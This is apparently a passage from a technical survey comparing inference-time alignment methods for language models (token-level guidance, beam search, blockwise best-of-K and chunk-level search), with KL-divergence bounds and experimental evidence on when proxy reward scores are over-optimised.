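PARGS has a higher average than ARGS on all three tasks, though the difference on dialogue is well within the noise. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of comparisons on summaries, 49% on dialogue (with 11% ties) and 42% on instructions (with 23% ties). The FUDGE scorer was also trained on prefixes but did worse than ARGS on all three tasks, so training on unfinished text is not enough by itself to beat ARGS.

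Best-of-10 scored much higher on average than any token-level method on dialogue and instructions, but those averages are too high if the reward model used for selection also measured the results. GPT-4, which was not involved in the selection, rated best-of-10 above PARGS in 53% of dialogue comparisons and 52% of instruction comparisons, while PARGS won 36% and 29%. On summaries, PARGS won 55%. Each comparison used one chosen setting per method, so the results do not show which method would over-optimise first.

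Xu and colleagues found a different ranking with their autoregressive reward model. They used 7-billion-parameter reward models to steer Tulu 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and evaluated the responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automated judge. Token-level guidance from the autoregressive reward model beat best-of-16 with a conventional one at every size. At 70 billion parameters, this guidance recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO achieved by tuning the large model. ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer, as one might expect if errors in prefix scores accumulate.

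In a separate dialogue test with 300 prompts and responses of up to 128 tokens, GPT-4 preferred their method to ARGS by 65% to 26%. The comparison with best-of-16 changes both the scorer and the granularity. Together with the PARGS results, it suggests that neither token-level guidance nor best-of-n is reliably better at moderate strength, and that the quality of the token scores matters a great deal.

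### A perfect expected-reward score can still miss the target

Even an exact prefix scorer would leave a gap between token-level guidance and the sequence-level target. To sample from p_base(y) · exp(λr(y)) one token at a time, the software would need the score

V_λ(z) = (1/λ) · log(average of exp(λr(y))),

where the average covers the base model's continuations after z. FUDGE and CD-Q estimate the average of r(y) instead. The two scores give the same token probabilities if the spread of possible rewards is the same after every candidate, but otherwise they can disagree badly.

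Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. After one opening, the base model finishes with a response scored 6 half the time and one scored −6 the other half. After a second opening, it always finishes with a response scored 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so a scorer that predicts expected reward perfectly gives the second opening the higher score, even though only the first can lead to the best response.

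Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either opening. The table gives the probability of the risky one.

| λ | Sequence-level target | Token-level guidance with exact expected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The expected reward describes what happens if guidance stops after the next token. But guidance continues, and at λ = 1 it would almost always turn the risky opening into the response scored 6. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level one, and they prove optimality only for the token-level one.

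Missing the target is not always harmful. If the score of 6 is wrong and the response is poor, sampling from the exact target would still return that response about 79% of the time, while expected-reward guidance would mostly avoid it. A scorer that averages over continuations gives less weight to a single overrated ending.

The 2025 paper goes the other way and gives each prefix the score of its best possible continuation. Its method, FaRMA, alternates between ordinary training on complete preference pairs and a loss that makes neighbouring scores consistent:

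½ (V(s) − max V(sz))²,

where the maximum is over all next tokens. The network scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, which makes this maximum affordable. In the example above, the risky opening gets 6 and the safe one gets 4.

The paper also finds that PARGS can score the opening of the best response below that of a mediocre one. This happens, for example, when the best response beats the mediocre one, but the mediocre one beats two bad responses that start in the same way as the best. The shared opening then wins only one comparison in three. Its score reflects how often it led to good responses in the preference data, even if a steered model could always finish it well.

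With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model summarising Reddit posts, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 0.98 without guidance. FaRMA generated the 100 summaries in 5 minutes, while PARGS and ARGS each took about half an hour. On dialogue, FaRMA averaged 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, but the standard errors were nearly 0.2, so FaRMA's advantage there is uncertain.

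V_λ approaches the expected reward as λ goes to zero and the highest attainable reward as λ becomes very large. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) makes the second point and gives examples in which choosing the highest-valued token at each step fails to find the best response, even though the values at some fixed λ are exact. When learned scores are imperfect, the highest one will often be an overestimate, as with the winner's curse in best-of-n, and the training loss passes the overestimate back to earlier prefixes. FaRMA's guarantee does not cover this problem because it assumes unlimited training data. The reported rewards do not rule out such overestimates, since the reward model used to measure those rewards may share some of the same errors.

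### Beam search

The methods so far build one response at a time. Beam search keeps several unfinished responses, called beams, extends each with many possible next tokens, and retains only the highest-scoring results. Using more beams widens the search for a high total score and so increases optimisation pressure.

With a preference-tuned model, the search needs no separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues add up their formula for β · V(z) over the tokens of a response. The intermediate values cancel, leaving

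β · log p_tuned = reward so far + β · log p_untuned + value of the current text − value of the prompt.

The value of the prompt is the same for every beam, so ranking beams by their probability under an ideally tuned model is equivalent to ranking them by a combination of reward, likelihood under the untuned model and prospects for future reward.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. The main experiment used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on summaries and one pass of DPO. They trained three versions with different values of β. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the one human labellers preferred. Searching with five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer.

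A second experiment used a public 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-J that the company CarperAI had tuned on the same dataset with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues tried one, two, five and seven beams before running out of memory. Two beams improved the win rate and shortened the summaries, while five and seven lowered the win rate and lengthened them. The useful width was smaller than for the DPO model, but the training method may not be the reason, because the two models also differ in size and architecture.

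GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, which makes the decline more convincing. In one example with 20 beams, the DPO model summarised a post about a needle injury at work and then began copying the post. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as reward over-optimisation, but they report beam search only for preference-tuned models, so some of the decline may come from searching for very probable text, regardless of what the model learned about preferences.

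*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) provides some support for that possibility. When the search ranked candidates by perplexity, a measure of how probable the text is under the model, no beam width above one improved accuracy for any of three models, and two of them got worse. On high-school biology questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy fell from 63.0% with a single sample to 59.7% with four beams. When a learned scorer for intermediate reasoning steps ranked the candidates instead, all three models did best with four beams. The width at which search starts to reduce accuracy therefore depends heavily on the score used to rank the beams.

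## Choosing one block of text at a time

Block selection runs the scorer less often than token-level guidance does, and each score covers more new text. Unlike best-of-n selection, it can still steer a response before the response is complete.

### Selecting a block

Mudgal and colleagues call the simplest version blockwise best-of-K. The developer sets the number of candidates, K, and the number of tokens in a block, M. The software then repeats three steps:

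1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each, independently, from the base model.
2. Score each continuation, together with the prompt and the text before it, using a prefix scorer.
3. Append the highest-scoring continuation to the response and discard the others.

It stops when it selects a continuation that contains the end-of-response token.

Suppose the review so far reads "The film was" and the base model generates three candidates for the next block, "slow in places, but", "well acted and often" and "superb, just superb, and". A scorer that overrates gushing text ranks the third highest, so it is added to the review. Every candidate for the following block then has to continue from that phrase.

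Generating the text takes about as much compute as best-of-n with n = K, but a reader can see the first block after M tokens instead of waiting for K complete responses. The scorer also runs less often than in token-level guidance. A 128-token response with 16-token blocks and K = 4 takes 32 scorer calls, while scoring ten candidates separately at every token takes 1,280.

Sampling from the base model also limits the harm one scoring error can do. A block with base probability p appears among the K candidates with probability at most Kp, so selection can multiply its probability by at most K, however much the scorer overrates it. In token-level guidance, the multiplier grows exponentially with the size of the error. Block selection has a much looser limit for a complete response, because the factors of K multiply across blocks. With K = 4 and eight blocks, selection could make a response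 up to 65,536 times as likely as under the base model.

### Keeping several unfinished responses

Blockwise best-of-K cannot return to a block that it has discarded. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep several alternatives with a method they call chunk-level beam search. It has three settings: the beam width W, the number of continuations K sampled from each beam, and the block length L.

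The search starts with W copies of the prompt. In each round, the software samples K alternative next blocks of L tokens for every unfinished response, which gives WK candidates when none has finished. It compares these candidates with any finished responses and keeps the W with the highest scores. Once all W responses are finished, it returns the one with the highest score.

The score is log p_tuned − log p_untuned for the whole text so far, computed with the same kind of model pair as in emulated fine-tuning. The software only has to sample from the base model, so it can steer a model whose probabilities a company keeps private. The scoring pair can use a different tokenizer from the base model, since the software can convert each block to ordinary text first. For a model behind an API, Zhou and colleagues used blocks of 100 tokens because the service had to reprocess the earlier text at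 every call.

Three other methods are special cases:

| Settings | Method |
|---|---|
| W = 1, with limited K and L | Blockwise best-of-K |
| W = 1, K = N, unlimited L | Best-of-N |
| L = 1, considering every possible next token | Token-level beam search |

When the search considers every token, the base model no longer limits the choice. With W = 1, for example, the search would take the highest-scoring token, however improbable it was under the base model. A limited K keeps the search close to what the base model would write. Zhou and colleagues warn that a larger WK or a smaller L strengthens the steering and may lead to large KL divergence and over-optimisation.

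### How pressure adds up over blocks

Beirami and colleagues prove that, for blockwise best-of-K,

KL divergence ≤ (average number of blocks) × (log K − (K − 1)/K).

The divergence of a complete response is the sum of the average divergences at each decision, and each decision is an ordinary best-of-K selection. The bound holds for any scorer.

A response of 128 tokens in 16-token blocks has eight blocks. With K = 4, each block adds at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence, for a total of at most about 5.1. The bound for best-of-n reaches this total only at about n = 441. The table repeats the calculation for other block lengths, still with 128 tokens and K = 4.

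| Block length (tokens) | Blocks | KL bound (nats) | Best-of-n with the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 1.27 | 9 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.55 | 34 |
| 16 | 8 | 5.09 | 441 |
| 8 | 16 | 10.18 | about 72,000 |

Block selection generates 512 tokens in every row, whereas best-of-441 generates more than 56,000. Halving the block length while keeping K fixed therefore doubles the bound with almost no extra generated text. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 16-token blocks with K = 4 achieved higher reward than best-of-16 on responses of up to 256 tokens, but the bound is 10.2 nats for sixteen blocks and 1.84 nats for best-of-16.

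These are upper bounds, and they are least accurate for short blocks. If the base model gives one candidate for the next token a probability of 95% and another 5%, selecting the best of four single tokens adds at most 0.12 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. For longer blocks of open-ended text, the formula is usually close. With K = 4, it is off by less than 0.03 nats per block if no possible block has a probability above 0.1%. Charts that use the bound may therefore make very short blocks look less efficient than they are. The bound also applies only when W = 1, because a wider beam chooses among more candidates.

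### Why short blocks need fewer samples

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the two extremes of block size in a simplified setting. A response consists of m symbols, which the base model draws independently. Each symbol has a reward between 0 and 1, and the reward of the response is the average of its symbols' rewards. The scorer measures every reward without error. One procedure samples n candidates for each symbol and keeps the best. The other samples n whole sequences and keeps the best.

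Tilting the whole sequence with strength λ gives the same distribution as tilting each symbol separately with strength λ/m, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the software could sample exactly from this distribution, both methods would therefore give the same average gold score, however badly the proxy measures it.

When best-of-n selection is applied to whole sequences, the number of samples needed for a given gain in average reward per symbol grows exponentially with sequence length. The chance that a random sequence of m symbols exceeds the expected average by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²), so finding one takes at least roughly exp(2mε²) samples. Selecting each symbol separately from n candidates avoids this growth. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and average μ, it raises the average to 1 − (1 − μ)^n at any length.

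For example, if sequences of 100 symbols have an average reward of 0.5 and the target is 0.7, choosing the better of two candidates for each symbol raises the average to 0.75 and requires generating only 200 symbols. Only about one random sequence in 25,000 reaches 0.7, so finding one by sampling whole sequences takes about 2.5 million symbols. However, the two-candidate method moves 13.1 nats from the base model, compared with about 9.1 for best-of-25,000.

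The paper reaches the same conclusion for soft best-of-n, but its formula contains an algebraic error. Let R be the average squared exponential weight of one symbol, divided by the square of the average weight. In the paper, the number of samples required for a sequence of m symbols grows as (R − 1)^m, but multiplying m independent weights gives R^m − 1. In the example above, tilting to an average reward of 0.7 gives R = 1.16, so the paper's formula would require fewer samples for longer sequences. The corrected formula grows exponentially with m, as the paper concludes.

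The paper acknowledges that language models do not draw tokens independently and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive. For instance, a final sentence can contradict a good opening, so a scorer has to predict what will follow. The analysis also leaves out proxy error, but this can be added using the film reviews. Suppose a review has eight independent sentences, each with the same probabilities and scores as the earlier ten-point reviews, where the proxy overrated the rare empty ones. The review's proxy and gold scores are the averages of its sentences' scores.

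| Method | KL bound (nats) | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 5.27 |
| Best of 3 for each sentence | 3.46 | 5.71 |
| Best of 64 complete reviews | 3.17 | 5.79 |
| Best of 64 for each sentence | 25.40 | 5.15 |

With 64 candidates, choosing one sentence at a time produces a worse review than the base model's, while choosing among complete reviews produces a better one. The two methods get almost the same gold score when their KL bounds are similar. In this example, sentence-level selection over-optimises with fewer candidates because it applies more optimisation pressure for the same number of candidates.

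### Length, helpfulness and summaries

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the base model and the starting point for the prefix scorers. Their first reward was the logarithm of the response's length, on conversations from Reddit. This reward was also the true goal, so there was no proxy error and over-optimisation was impossible. The prefix scorers could still make mistakes, because they had to predict the final length from unfinished text.

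The earlier result, in which six candidates per block matched best-of-50, used the CD-Q scorer. For a given divergence, token-level guidance increased length more than DPO and its variant IPO did, but less than blockwise CD-Q did.

The FUDGE scorer did much worse than CD-Q at selecting blocks. Mudgal and colleagues then used both scorers to predict the length of complete responses and found FUDGE's predictions much noisier. They suspect that this noise explains its poor results. If so, errors in the prefix scorer can undermine block selection even when the reward itself is perfect.

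In the second experiment, they steered responses towards helpfulness and harmlessness with scorers trained on a learned reward model. A much larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each steered response with one from the base model. Token-level guidance gained little over the methods that tuned the model's weights. Choosing blocks gave a substantial improvement with either scorer, and best-of-K did best. The judge's preferences may partly reflect length, since block selection also made the responses longer. On summaries of Reddit posts, CD-Q with blocks again did better than IPO and worse than best-of-K. The summary test did not include token-level guidance.

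They also varied the block size in the helpfulness and harmlessness test, stopping at 32 tokens because longer blocks would have lost most of their efficiency advantage over best-of-K. Smaller blocks generally had lower win rates at the same KL bound. Some of this difference may come from the bound, which can overstate the divergence of short blocks, although that error should be small for blocks of 16 or 32 tokens.

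Block selection probably made few decisions per response in these tests. In one chart, K = 32 corresponds to a divergence of about 5 nats. Each block contributes up to 2.5 nats at that K, so a typical response had about two blocks. Block selection was therefore much closer to best-of-K, which makes only one decision per response, than to token-level guidance.

Mudgal and colleagues kept the divergence below 10 nats because earlier work had found signs of over-optimisation beyond that point. Their results show which method gained more within this range, but not which would start to decline first.

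*CoDe* (2025) studies block selection in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It offers a theoretical reason for the good results with blocks, arguing that block selection lies between two almost optimal methods and is therefore also optimal. This fits the length experiment but not the other two, where best-of-K won. "Optimal" also refers to the reward being optimised, so the argument does not guarantee a better gold score.

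### Does scorer noise explain the gap?

Best-of-K used the reward model, while the other two methods used the less accurate prefix scorers. The accuracies given earlier, about 71% and 63%, both come from scoring complete responses.

A rough calculation suggests that this difference in accuracy could explain the gap between blocks and best-of-K even if granularity had no effect. If quality and scoring errors are normally distributed, an accuracy of a implies a correlation of sin(π(a − 0.5)) between the score and people's preferences. This gives correlations of 0.61 for the reward model and 0.40 for CD-Q. The expected gain from best-of-n is proportional to this correlation, so CD-Q would gain about two-thirds as much as the reward model even if it chose among complete responses.

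It does not account for the gap between tokens and blocks, because those methods shared the same scorers. Block length may matter here for another reason. Two candidates that differ by one token usually have similar prospects, while the scorer's errors may be no smaller than for longer blocks. Suppose the true values of candidate blocks have variance Mv, which grows with the block length M, and the scorer's independent errors have a fixed variance E. With normal distributions, the gain at a given divergence is then roughly proportional to

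√(Mv / (Mv + E)).

When E = 0, block length makes no difference. If E equals the true variance for 16-token blocks, the factor is 0.24 for single tokens, 0.58 for 8-token blocks, 0.71 for 16, 0.82 for 32 and 0.94 for 128. This matches the general pattern in the experiments, where blocks kept up with best-of-K when the scorer was accurate and shorter blocks did worse when it was noisy. The formula does not predict an outright fall in the gold score. That would require errors that systematically raise the scores of bad text, such as extra credit for gushing in every block.

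Two other results fit less well. When Mudgal and colleagues applied the CD-Q scorer to a different base model, PaLM 2-XS, without retraining it, CD-Q matched best-of-K on helpfulness and harmlessness, even though a scorer should not become more accurate on a model it was not trained for. Block selection also matched best-of-K at K = 4 when both used a model tuned with DPO. The gap may therefore depend on the base model or be partly noise. A direct test would have used CD-Q to choose among complete responses, but best-of-K always used the reward model.

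### Varying the block length

Much of the work since 2025 concerns reasoning problems, where the answer's correctness can serve as the gold score. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared selecting intermediate blocks by predicted value with selecting them at random, keeping the block size, search width and final weighted vote the same. Selecting by predicted value gave higher accuracy across the tested compute budgets. This is good evidence that the scores of unfinished solutions contained useful information, but the experiment did not compare block lengths.

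*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes the interval between scores adjustable. Its method scores candidates after an initial step and extends only those it keeps before scoring again, so it uses no compute on extending the rest. Both this paper and *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) aim to get the best performance from a given amount of compute. According to the 2026 paper, there was still no rigorous theory of when each interval is best. An interval that uses compute efficiently may still lead to over-optimisation sooner.

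*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tracks both the proxy score and accuracy. It compares best-of-n with a method that repeatedly revises segments of a response, using the reward model's gradients to choose the changes. The test used Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. As n rose to 48, best-of-n's proxy score increased sharply and its accuracy dropped. The segment method used at most eight revision steps, and its proxy score stayed stable.

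The paper's hypothesis is that considering few candidates exposes the method to fewer extreme scoring errors. This is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how they produce candidates and how many they consider, so the result cannot be attributed to working on segments. Even a few candidates per segment can add up to strong optimisation pressure over a long response, as the KL bound shows.

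Zhou and colleagues tested block length more directly. They used a gold reward model to label pairs of responses and trained a small GPT-2 model on the labels with DPO. The tuned and untuned versions then steered larger models, and the gold reward model scored the results. For film reviews, the gold model was a sentiment classifier, and for summaries, it was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons.

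With W = 4 and K = 4, shorter blocks gave higher gold scores on film reviews, while an intermediate length was best for summaries. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of an unfinished review predicts that of the finished one fairly reliably, whereas a summary needs changes that span several words. In a separate test with 5-token blocks and WK fixed at 16, the best settings were W = 1 and K = 16 for reviews, and W = 8 and K = 2 for summaries. Keeping more beams probably helped with summaries because early choices are harder to judge in a summary than in a review.

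Over-optimisation is another possible reason why very short blocks did worse on summaries. Shortening the blocks with W and K fixed also increases the pressure, because a 60-token summary goes through two rounds of selection with 30-token blocks and twelve with 5-token blocks. The block-length results include only the gold score, so they cannot rule out a failure of the search itself, perhaps from discarding good openings too early.

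## The same scores applied to tokens, blocks and complete responses: sentiment, summaries and instructions

A direct comparison of tokens, blocks and complete responses requires the same score at each level. Zhou and colleagues did this with a log-probability ratio, and *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added a trained prefix scorer. Both papers cover positive film reviews, summaries and general instructions. The film-review task comes from earlier work on sentiment control, which mostly lacked an independent gold score.

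### Early sentiment control

FUDGE, from 2021, used token-level guidance to control topic, formality and poetic form. DExperts, from the same year, applied it to sentiment. Its developers fine-tuned one language model on positive sentences from film reviews and another on negative ones, then sampled each token from

p(z) ∝ p_base(z) · (p_positive(z) / p_negative(z))^λ.

This has the same form as emulated fine-tuning, with a model of negative text in place of the untuned model.

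Reward-Augmented Decoding, which Deng and Raffel introduced in 2023, returned to a prefix scorer and the exponential weighting described earlier. Its small reward model processes text strictly from left to right, so it can reuse its calculations for the earlier text.

Both projects steered GPT-2 Large and counted how many continuations a sentiment classifier labelled positive. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger language model. Reward-Augmented Decoding produced more positive text than earlier token-level methods at similar fluency, and raising λ made the text more positive but less fluent.

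If the same classifier both steers the model and judges its output, the evaluation has no separate gold score to reveal over-optimisation. DExperts and Reward-Augmented Decoding used a separate classifier to judge, which is better, but it was trained on the same collection of film-review sentences that supplied training data for the steering models. Classifiers with similar training data are likely to overrate some of the same texts.

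Suppose the steering score is the sum of true quality, an error shared with the judging classifier, and an error that isn't shared, and that these three parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. For every point gained on the steering score, true quality then rises by a third of a point on average, but the judging classifier's score rises by two-thirds. Perplexity is useful for detecting broken sentences, but of little use for detecting fluent praise that would fit any film.

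### Film reviews and summaries with GPT-2 scorers

Zhou and colleagues separated the two scores in the way Gao and colleagues had. Their gold score for film reviews came from DistilBERT, a small language model that others had fine-tuned to classify reviews from the film site IMDb:

gold score = log p(positive) − log p(negative).

A score of 0 means the classifier assigns a 50% probability that the review is positive, and a score of 4.6 means 99%. The gold classifier reached 92.8% accuracy on validation data, and the gold reward model for summaries reached 73.6%.

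To mimic human feedback, the gold models labelled pairs of responses at random, with the higher-scoring response more likely to be preferred. The proxy score was the log ratio from the tuned and untuned 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models described earlier. The researchers used it to adjust tokens, to select 5-token blocks with W = 4 and K = 4, and to choose the best of 16 complete responses. Token-level guidance worked only on larger GPT-2 models, because it requires a shared vocabulary. The other two methods also steered Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

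Token-level guidance had the highest gold scores on film reviews, with block selection second. On summaries, block selection beat both other methods by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues again attribute this difference to the longer changes that summaries need, whereas swapping one word, such as "hate" for "love", is often enough to change a review's sentiment.

Token-level guidance has one advantage in this comparison, because its result is the best of five guidance strengths, while the block settings were the same for every model. The paper divides the log ratio by its strength parameter, so the best value for reviews, 1/4, multiplies the score by four and is the strongest setting tested. If the gold score was highest there, token-level guidance had not yet over-optimised on this task, and the gold score may peak at a stronger setting. Liu and colleagues likewise show the best of four strengths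 for sentiment and summaries. Neither paper gives the gold score at every strength, even in its appendices, so we can't tell much from these results about how a badly chosen strength would affect token-level guidance.

The gold score for reviews also leaves little room to measure real improvement, because the tuned GPT-2 model already scores about 4.6 by itself. In one sample, GPT-2 Large under token-level guidance continues a review with a passage about loving comedies and childhood favourites. It scores 4.85, or about 99.2% confidence, although the printed passage doesn't discuss any particular film. A method can therefore avoid over-optimisation by this measure and still produce reviews that tell the reader nothing about a film.

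### More candidates per block

Zhou and colleagues' test of beam width and candidate numbers shows a clearer sign of decline. With K = 1, the search extends every unfinished response once and discards none, so it is the same as best-of-n with n = W. With W = 1, it is ordinary block selection. These two settings therefore compare complete responses with 5-token blocks, using the same number of candidates and the same GPT-2 scorer. Each entry below is the gold score for GPT-2 XL, then for Llama 2 7B, averaged over three random seeds.

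| Candidates | Reviews, best-of-n | Reviews, blocks | Summaries, best-of-n | Summaries, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77, 1.86 | 1.77, 1.86 | −0.87, 0.65 | −0.87, 0.65 |
| 2 | 2.43, 2.26 | 3.13, 2.81 | −0.44, 0.80 | −0.11, 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.96, 2.65 | 3.85, 3.49 | −0.29, 0.90 | 0.15, 1.50 |
| 8 | 3.35, 2.91 | 4.31, 3.91 | −0.22, 1.02 | 0.02, 1.49 |
| 16 | 3.57, 3.12 | 4.61, 4.09 | −0.22, 1.08 | −0.20, 1.35 |

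On film reviews, both methods improve up to 16 candidates. On summaries, best-of-n levels off or keeps rising, but block selection peaks at four candidates for both models and then declines. At 16 candidates, block selection has lost about a third of its gain over the base model for GPT-2 XL and a little under a fifth for Llama 2 7B.

Block selection over-optimises with fewer candidates than best-of-n here, but it also applies much more optimisation pressure for the same number of candidates. A 60-token summary has 12 blocks, so the bound on the KL divergence is 2.3 nats with two candidates per block, 7.6 with four and 22 with sixteen, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. With two candidates per block, block selection has a higher gold score than best-of-16 on both models, at a similar bound and with an eighth of the generated text. Its gold score declines only at divergences far above any that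 best-of-n reached in this test.

The fall may not be over-optimisation, because the results don't include the average log ratio, which may have fallen too. Keeping more beams avoided most of the fall. With 16 candidates per round, widening the beam from one to eight raised the gold score on summaries from −0.20 to 1.01 for GPT-2 XL and from 1.35 to 1.65 for Llama 2 7B. Zhou and colleagues think the extra beams helped the search avoid local optima, which are openings that score best early on but don't lead to the best summaries. A wide beam also selects less harshly, since it keeps half the candidates in each round instead of one in sixteen. The log ratios could separate these explanations. Higher ratios with the wide beam would mean the narrow search had failed to find the summaries that score best on that ratio, while higher ratios with the narrow beam would mean it had exploited errors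 in the scorer.

A later paper, *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used a more elaborate method, Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on promising branches while still exploring others. It also reports gains on summaries, with the score of Llama 3 8B rising from 1.89 to 2.19. This fits the search-failure explanation somewhat better. The paper describes the gain as a 15.9% improvement, but the percentage means little because the zero point of a learned reward is usually arbitrary.

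### Log ratios and trained prefix scorers

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of score on the same film-review and summary tasks. The first was the GPT-2 log ratio. For the second, they trained a GPT-2 reward model on the same preference pairs, then used FUDGE to train a prefix scorer on its rewards. They used each score to steer GPT-2 models with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters, both per token and per block.

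When used to select blocks, the prefix scorer improved the gold score considerably on both tasks, and the log ratio improved it less. The log ratio did better on tokens, where it raised the gold score on film reviews substantially while the prefix scorer made little difference. Their combined method, Integrated Value Guidance, uses the log ratio to adjust each token and the prefix scorer to select among the resulting blocks. It had the highest gold score of the methods they compared on both tasks.

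They explain the difference between tasks as Zhou and colleagues do, but acknowledge that they have no theory of why each score suits a different level.

The noise model from the comparison of block lengths suggests that the choice between a prefix scorer and a log ratio depends on block length. In that model, a prefix scorer with a fixed error variance E has a factor of √(Mv / (Mv + E)), which rises with the block length M. A log ratio is a sum with one term per token. If each term has an independent error of variance e, the total error variance is Me, and the factor is √(v / (v + e)) at any block length. The prefix scorer is therefore better when M exceeds E/e. For example, if its error variance is ten times that of a single log-ratio term, the log ratio is better for blocks under ten tokens and worse for longer ones. Actual errors are unlikely to be independent, since a tuned model that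 overrates long answers may do so at every token.

The prefix scorer might have had little effect simply because the scale of its scores made the guidance weak, even if its ratings were accurate. If it rates two candidate tokens 0.05 apart, a guidance strength of 2, the highest that Liu and colleagues list, changes their odds by only about 10%.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests, without measuring it, that errors may cascade when the software applies an imperfect prefix scorer at every token. It also points out that in block selection, all candidates for the next block share the same opening, so they may be too alike for selection to help much.

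However, prefix scorers can work well on tokens. *Value Augmented Sampling* (Han, 2024) guides each token with estimates of expected reward and reports results comparable to best-of-128 on summaries and dialogue, with less computation. Best-of-128 is a demanding comparison, with a KL bound of 3.9 nats. The weak results with GPT-2 scorers therefore reflect those particular scorers and settings, not a general limit of token-level guidance.

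### General instructions

Both papers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. The main measure is a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often GPT-4 Turbo would prefer the steered model's response if both responses were the same length. The researchers also scored the responses with two public reward models, UltraRM and Starling, that were not used for steering.

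Liu and colleagues computed their log ratio from Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO, and based their prefix scorer on a separate reward model built from Llama 3. The next table shows the results for Llama-2-70b-chat with two beams, two continuations per beam and 30-token blocks. Higher is better in every column, including the negative one.

| Method | Starling | UltraRM | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
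|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −5.61 | 1.94 | 16.93 | 15.71 |
| Log ratio on tokens | −5.47 | 2.16 | 16.07 | 15.44 |
| Prefix scorer on tokens | −5.57 | 1.87 | not measured | not measured |
| Log ratio on blocks | −5.43 | 2.29 | 18.57 | 17.97 |
| Prefix scorer on blocks | −5.26 | 2.79 | 19.32 | 19.06 |
| Prefix scorer, best-of-n | −5.30 | 2.58 | 18.70 | 18.38 |
| Log ratio on tokens and blocks | −5.33 | 2.50 | 17.38 | 17.40 |
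| Log ratio on tokens, prefix scorer on blocks | −5.11 | 3.08 | 20.72 | 21.26 |

The best-of-n row tests blocks against complete responses with the same prefix scorer choosing both, whereas Mudgal and colleagues had used a more accurate scorer for complete responses than for blocks. Blocks had the higher length-controlled win rate for all four base models, and again when the researchers replaced the Tulu scores with ones they had trained from Llama 2 7B. This supports the view that best-of-n won the earlier comparison because of its better scorer.

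The paper gives the pool size as n = 16 in the caption of its main chart but as n = 4 in the appendix, where the stated reason is to keep the compute comparison fair. The appendix's figure is more plausible, because two beams with two continuations each also make four candidates. If n was 16, block selection won with fewer candidates, and its advantage at equal compute is larger than it appears.

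Zhou and colleagues found the same ranking with log ratios. Across five base models and two sources of guidance, block selection beat best-of-n in all ten comparisons at an equal number of candidates. Some margins were small, such as 20.07% against 19.59% for GPT-3.5 with 100-token blocks.

### Higher rewards and lower win rates

In the second row of the table, token-level guidance raises both reward models' scores while the length-controlled win rate falls from 16.93% to 16.07%. This looks like over-optimisation, with the reward models as proxies and the judge as the gold score. But the evidence is weak, because with 805 prompts the standard error of a win rate near 17% is about 1.3 percentage points, larger than the 0.86-point fall.

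Zhou and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with the same Tulu models and a strength of 1, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 16.18% to 16.58%. Their unguided figure for Llama-2-70b-chat is 0.75 points below Liu and colleagues' figure, so ordinary variation between runs could explain most of the fall.

The log ratio steered the model, but the tables don't report its average, and the scores that rose were different ones. The two settings, no guidance and a strength of 1, are also too few to show a curve with a peak. GPT-4 Turbo is a learned judge with its own flaws, so its disagreement with two reward models doesn't establish which is closer to what people want.

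The same pattern is more consistent when token-level guidance is added to block selection. For both figures in each entry, the log ratio was used to select blocks; for the second, it was also used to adjust the tokens.

| Base model | UltraRM | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.78, then 1.86 | 11.96, then 11.76 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 2.29, then 2.50 | 18.57, then 17.38 |
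| Mistral 7B | 2.74, then 2.77 | 22.77, then 20.47 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.38, then 2.56 | 28.62, then 27.67 |

Starling's scores also rose in all four cases, and the raw win rates fell. Four falls are less likely to be noise than one, although they share the same prompts, judge and scorer. Using one imperfect score at two levels favours the same errors twice, which should bring over-optimisation closer. With the scores trained from Llama 2 7B, however, the same addition raised the length-controlled win rate for three of the four models, so the problem may lie with the Tulu log ratio.

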